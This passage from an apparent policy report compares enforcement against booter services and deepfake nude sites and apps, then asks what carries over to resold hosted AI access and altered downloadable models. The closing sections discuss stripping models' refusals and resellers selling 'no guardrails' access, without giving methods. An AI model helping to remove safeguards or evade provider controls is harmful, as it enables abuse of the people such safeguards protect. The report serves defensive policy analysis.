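In December 2022, police in several countries launched a larger operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied it with the help of the police. The FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and police arrested seven people. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time.

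Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically within two days and under a nearly identical name. But the sites that returned after the first wave got 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals.

Attacks fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave and returned to their earlier level in about six weeks. The first wave prevented roughly 2 to 5% of a year's attacks. This estimate may be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no clear effect.

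Attacks recovered even though visits to the old sites didn't. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new booters or to other ways of attacking. The two largest booters also survived both waves. The people who left after the first wave may have been the least committed, which would explain why the second wave deterred so few.

The operation may have had slower effects that don't show up in attack counts. Some operators put their software up for sale or looked for legal programming work. On one large hacking forum, people had stopped claiming that booters were legal, and some worried about arrest. The police had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post on the study, argues that these sites undermined trust in the whole market, since any new site might belong to the police. But the fake sites received only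 about 7,000 visits in two months, so most customers probably never saw one.

### Services that make fake nudes

In the summer of 2024, a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year of probation over AI-made nudes of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make the images was still available online. Prosecutors can catch children who share such images, but each case stops only a few users and doesn't stop the supplier from operating.

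In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites under laws against deepfake and child pornography and California's unfair competition law. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) that his office did not yet know who owned many of the sites. They operated from Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere.

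By June 2025, San Francisco had its first settlement. Briver, a company that allegedly ran two of the deepfake pornography sites, agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* describes the ten sites as among the most visited of their kind in the world.

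The case has since grown to cover 22 services. In the Indicator interview *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said the city had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected to win by default against at least three others. Eleven of the original sites had closed, "at least in California".

A site that merely blocks Californians still serves everyone else, and Californians can get round the block by disguising their location. The city has not published figures on how many fake nudes people made before and after it acted, or on where the closed sites' customers went. Eleven closures are a real achievement for one city's lawyers, but like the EPA's investigations, they measure enforcement rather than its effect.

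#### From websites to app stores

Customers can also find these tools in ordinary app stores. In July 2026 Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

The letters relied on a California law that covers people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making of non-consensual deepfake pornography. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a TechCrunch story, says the city accused both companies of processing payments for illegal purchases despite almost a year of warnings. The city gave them 28 days to get in touch and warned of possible civil penalties.

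Apple responded within days. It said that its rules already banned such apps, that it had removed three of them and that it was closing their developers' accounts. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) also describes the removals as a response to the city's legal action. This was much faster than the effort to find and serve website owners, which had lasted almost two years.

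Enforcement didn't clear the app stores of these apps. In December 2026, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cited a Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps capable of making deepfakes. This doesn't prove that the number had grown since July, because the city's letters named particular apps and Wired searched for as many as it could find. Wired's headline describes the apps as mundane ones that hide abusive features, which suggests that one effect of banning obvious undressing apps may be that developers describe their products differently.

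Sherman, who campaigns for the women's rights group UltraViolet, also cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from "nudify" apps. This figure is a poor measure of the size of the trade because it apparently includes Grok, a general chatbot whose subscribers mostly pay for other things.

Prosecutors have also seized sites that publish the finished images. In June 2026, the Justice Department took down sites showing fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) reports that in September the New York district attorney Alvin Bragg seized a dozen sites that depicted about 1,200 people. These seizures may spare victims some humiliation, but the tools that made the images still work.

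#### A study of what happened next

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of AI enforcement. It measures the sharing of fake sexual images rather than tampering with the models that make them, but the two are closely connected.

On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, shut down because an essential service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined three other sites where people shared or requested fake nudes. If the new law and the closure had deterred people, activity on those sites should have fallen.

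To estimate what would have happened without the law, the researchers combined figures from other pornographic sections of each site, weighted so that the mix closely tracked the deepfake section before the law passed. They then used this mix as a forecast for the following 23 weeks.

Activity rose above the forecast on all three sites. On one large forum, the deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than forecast and 111 more newly active contributors. A second site had 103 more AI-generated posts a week, and a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan had about 3,300 more posts. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

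The study is good evidence against a large, quick deterrent effect, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase. On the first forum, activity began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. People may have been anticipating the new law or reacting to British online-safety rules that took effect that month. 4chan was also offline for most of the second half of April, and there were too few other boards to compare it with for its result to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

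Better software is another possible explanation. Image generators improved quickly in 2025, which would raise the number of AI fakes without affecting the other kinds of pornography used for the forecast. This fits the second site's results, where posts labelled as AI-generated increased but posts labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

The study also covered a period when the law was new. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the three sites were removing images. They conclude that users knew about the law but weren't deterred by it, and suggest that active enforcement might deter them better.

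### Pressure on intermediaries

The outcome in several of these cases depended on an intermediary, a business that the offenders relied on. The forum that closed its booter section, the app stores and MrDeepfakes' service provider all had more to lose than the people using them, and were easier to find. An intermediary can often act within a day, without anyone proving who the offender is.

PayPal once closed accounts linked to booters. Research cited by Collier and colleagues found that only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway, until police arrested its operators. Booters in general have since moved to cryptocurrency, so closing payment accounts would presumably achieve less today. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, also turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream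 payment firms withdrew.

Offenders can switch other suppliers too. In the first wave of seizures in 2022, 88% of the booters' web addresses were registered in the United States, where the FBI could easily seize them. By the second wave the share had fallen to 69%. These percentages come from small numbers, but the drop suggests that operators were learning to avoid American companies.

Closing a hub can also send its users to places with weaker rules. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. In 2018 Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, and two large advertising sites closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research which found that, within months, both adverts for commercial sex and visits to foreign sites beyond the reach of American law had increased.

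An intermediary might do more damage by making a service unreliable than by closing it. An illegal seller can replace a closed site the next day, but will struggle to keep customers if the product works only half the time. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) tested this idea in an online experiment with a simulated market. Preventing some goods from arriving made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Real criminals may not react as the participants did.

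#### Blocking lawful use

An intermediary that faces penalties for hosting illegal material, and earns little from any one customer, has good reason to remove anything doubtful. Google, for example, cut short the Norwegian police's anti-cybercrime adverts for allegedly violating a policy against "circumventing systems".

A badly drafted law can lead services to block legitimate uses. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, says Minnesota's law against undressing tools doesn't require the image to be non-consensual and counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. An image service trying to comply might refuse to edit an ordinary beach photograph, or a picture an adult had made of themselves. Masnick accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping abuse but thinks the law is unconstitutionally broad. Legal experts told the Daily Journal that San Francisco's lawsuit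 could also lead to wider First Amendment challenges.

The risk of blocking lawful use is even greater for altered language models, because security testers and researchers rely on them. If Hugging Face had to pay a penalty for each altered model that a criminal used, its simplest response would be to delete all altered models. Criminals could still use saved copies, but a university laboratory that followed the site's rules would lose access.

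### What carries over to AI models

How well enforcement works seems to depend on whether investigators can trace offenders, how many suppliers there are, how easily someone can copy or replace what they supply, and whether the authorities can act across borders.

| Activity | Tracing offenders | Number of suppliers | Copying or replacing | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel tampering | Trucks have number plates and repair shops have addresses | Many shops and parts sellers | Someone must work on each truck | Trucks and most shops are within national reach |
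| Booters | Police can identify some operators | About 100 in late 2022 | A new address takes a day or two | Police can seize American web addresses |
| Fake-nude services | San Francisco could not name many owners at first | 22 services in one lawsuit and hundreds of apps | Public models do most of the work | A court order may only block one state |
| Resold access to hosted AI | The provider sees the account and the requests, if not always the person | Okta found more than half a dozen services | The seller needs new accounts | The provider can close an account anywhere |
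| Altered downloadable models | Often only a pseudonym | Thousands of models on one site | Anyone can copy the file | Copies remain on private computers |

Resold access to hosted models closely resembles the booter trade, and the lessons carry over fairly well. Many small booters had no equipment and resold attacks from larger ones. In the traffic that Vu and colleagues recorded, ten suppliers accounted for 97% of these resale requests. The seizure of Webstresser also seems to have disabled several smaller booters. AI resellers such as Kriminal also depend on a few suppliers, but these are large, lawful companies that can cut them off without a court order.

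The booter studies also suggest that providers should act against many resellers at once. If only one closes, its customers can move to a rival, whereas the broad disruptions of 2016 and 2018 left customers unsure where to go. Police could manage an operation of that size only every few years, and the market recovered in between, but providers can close accounts every day. They would have to cooperate with each other, though, because a reseller that loses access to Claude can switch to Grok.

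Providers can make a reseller's product unreliable, too. OpenAI already moves some suspicious accounts to a version of its model that refuses more. A reseller who has promised customers "no guardrails" would then face complaints and refunds, possibly without knowing which of its accounts OpenAI had noticed. Police could add to customers' distrust by running fake resellers, as they did with booters.

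Most of this fails for downloaded models. A booter has to send traffic for every attack, so its customers' attacks stop when police take its equipment offline. But an altered model keeps working after the site that distributed it closes. According to KQED, San Francisco argues in its complaint that even when developers add safeguards to new releases of image models, the older releases and the versions that people have trained to make pornography "continue to circulate online".

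The advertising campaigns would be hard to copy as well. Police could truthfully tell teenagers that using a booter was a crime. In most places they can't say the same about removing a model's refusals, because doing so usually isn't a crime. An advert could warn people about crimes they might commit with the model, but someone who only wants fewer refusals would have no reason to worry.

Enforcement could still affect casual users. Booters that came back under a slightly different name lost most of their visitors, even though they were easy to find. If hosting sites removed altered models, many people who now download the first one they see might not bother to look elsewhere. Removal would do little to stop a determined criminal, who needs only one surviving copy.

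Enforcement could also do more against the largest models, because their users mostly depend on a company such as Abliteration. Such a company needs computing power, a website and a way to take payments, which expose it to the same pressure as a booter. This advantage will shrink as models small enough to run on a laptop gain abilities that now require a data centre.
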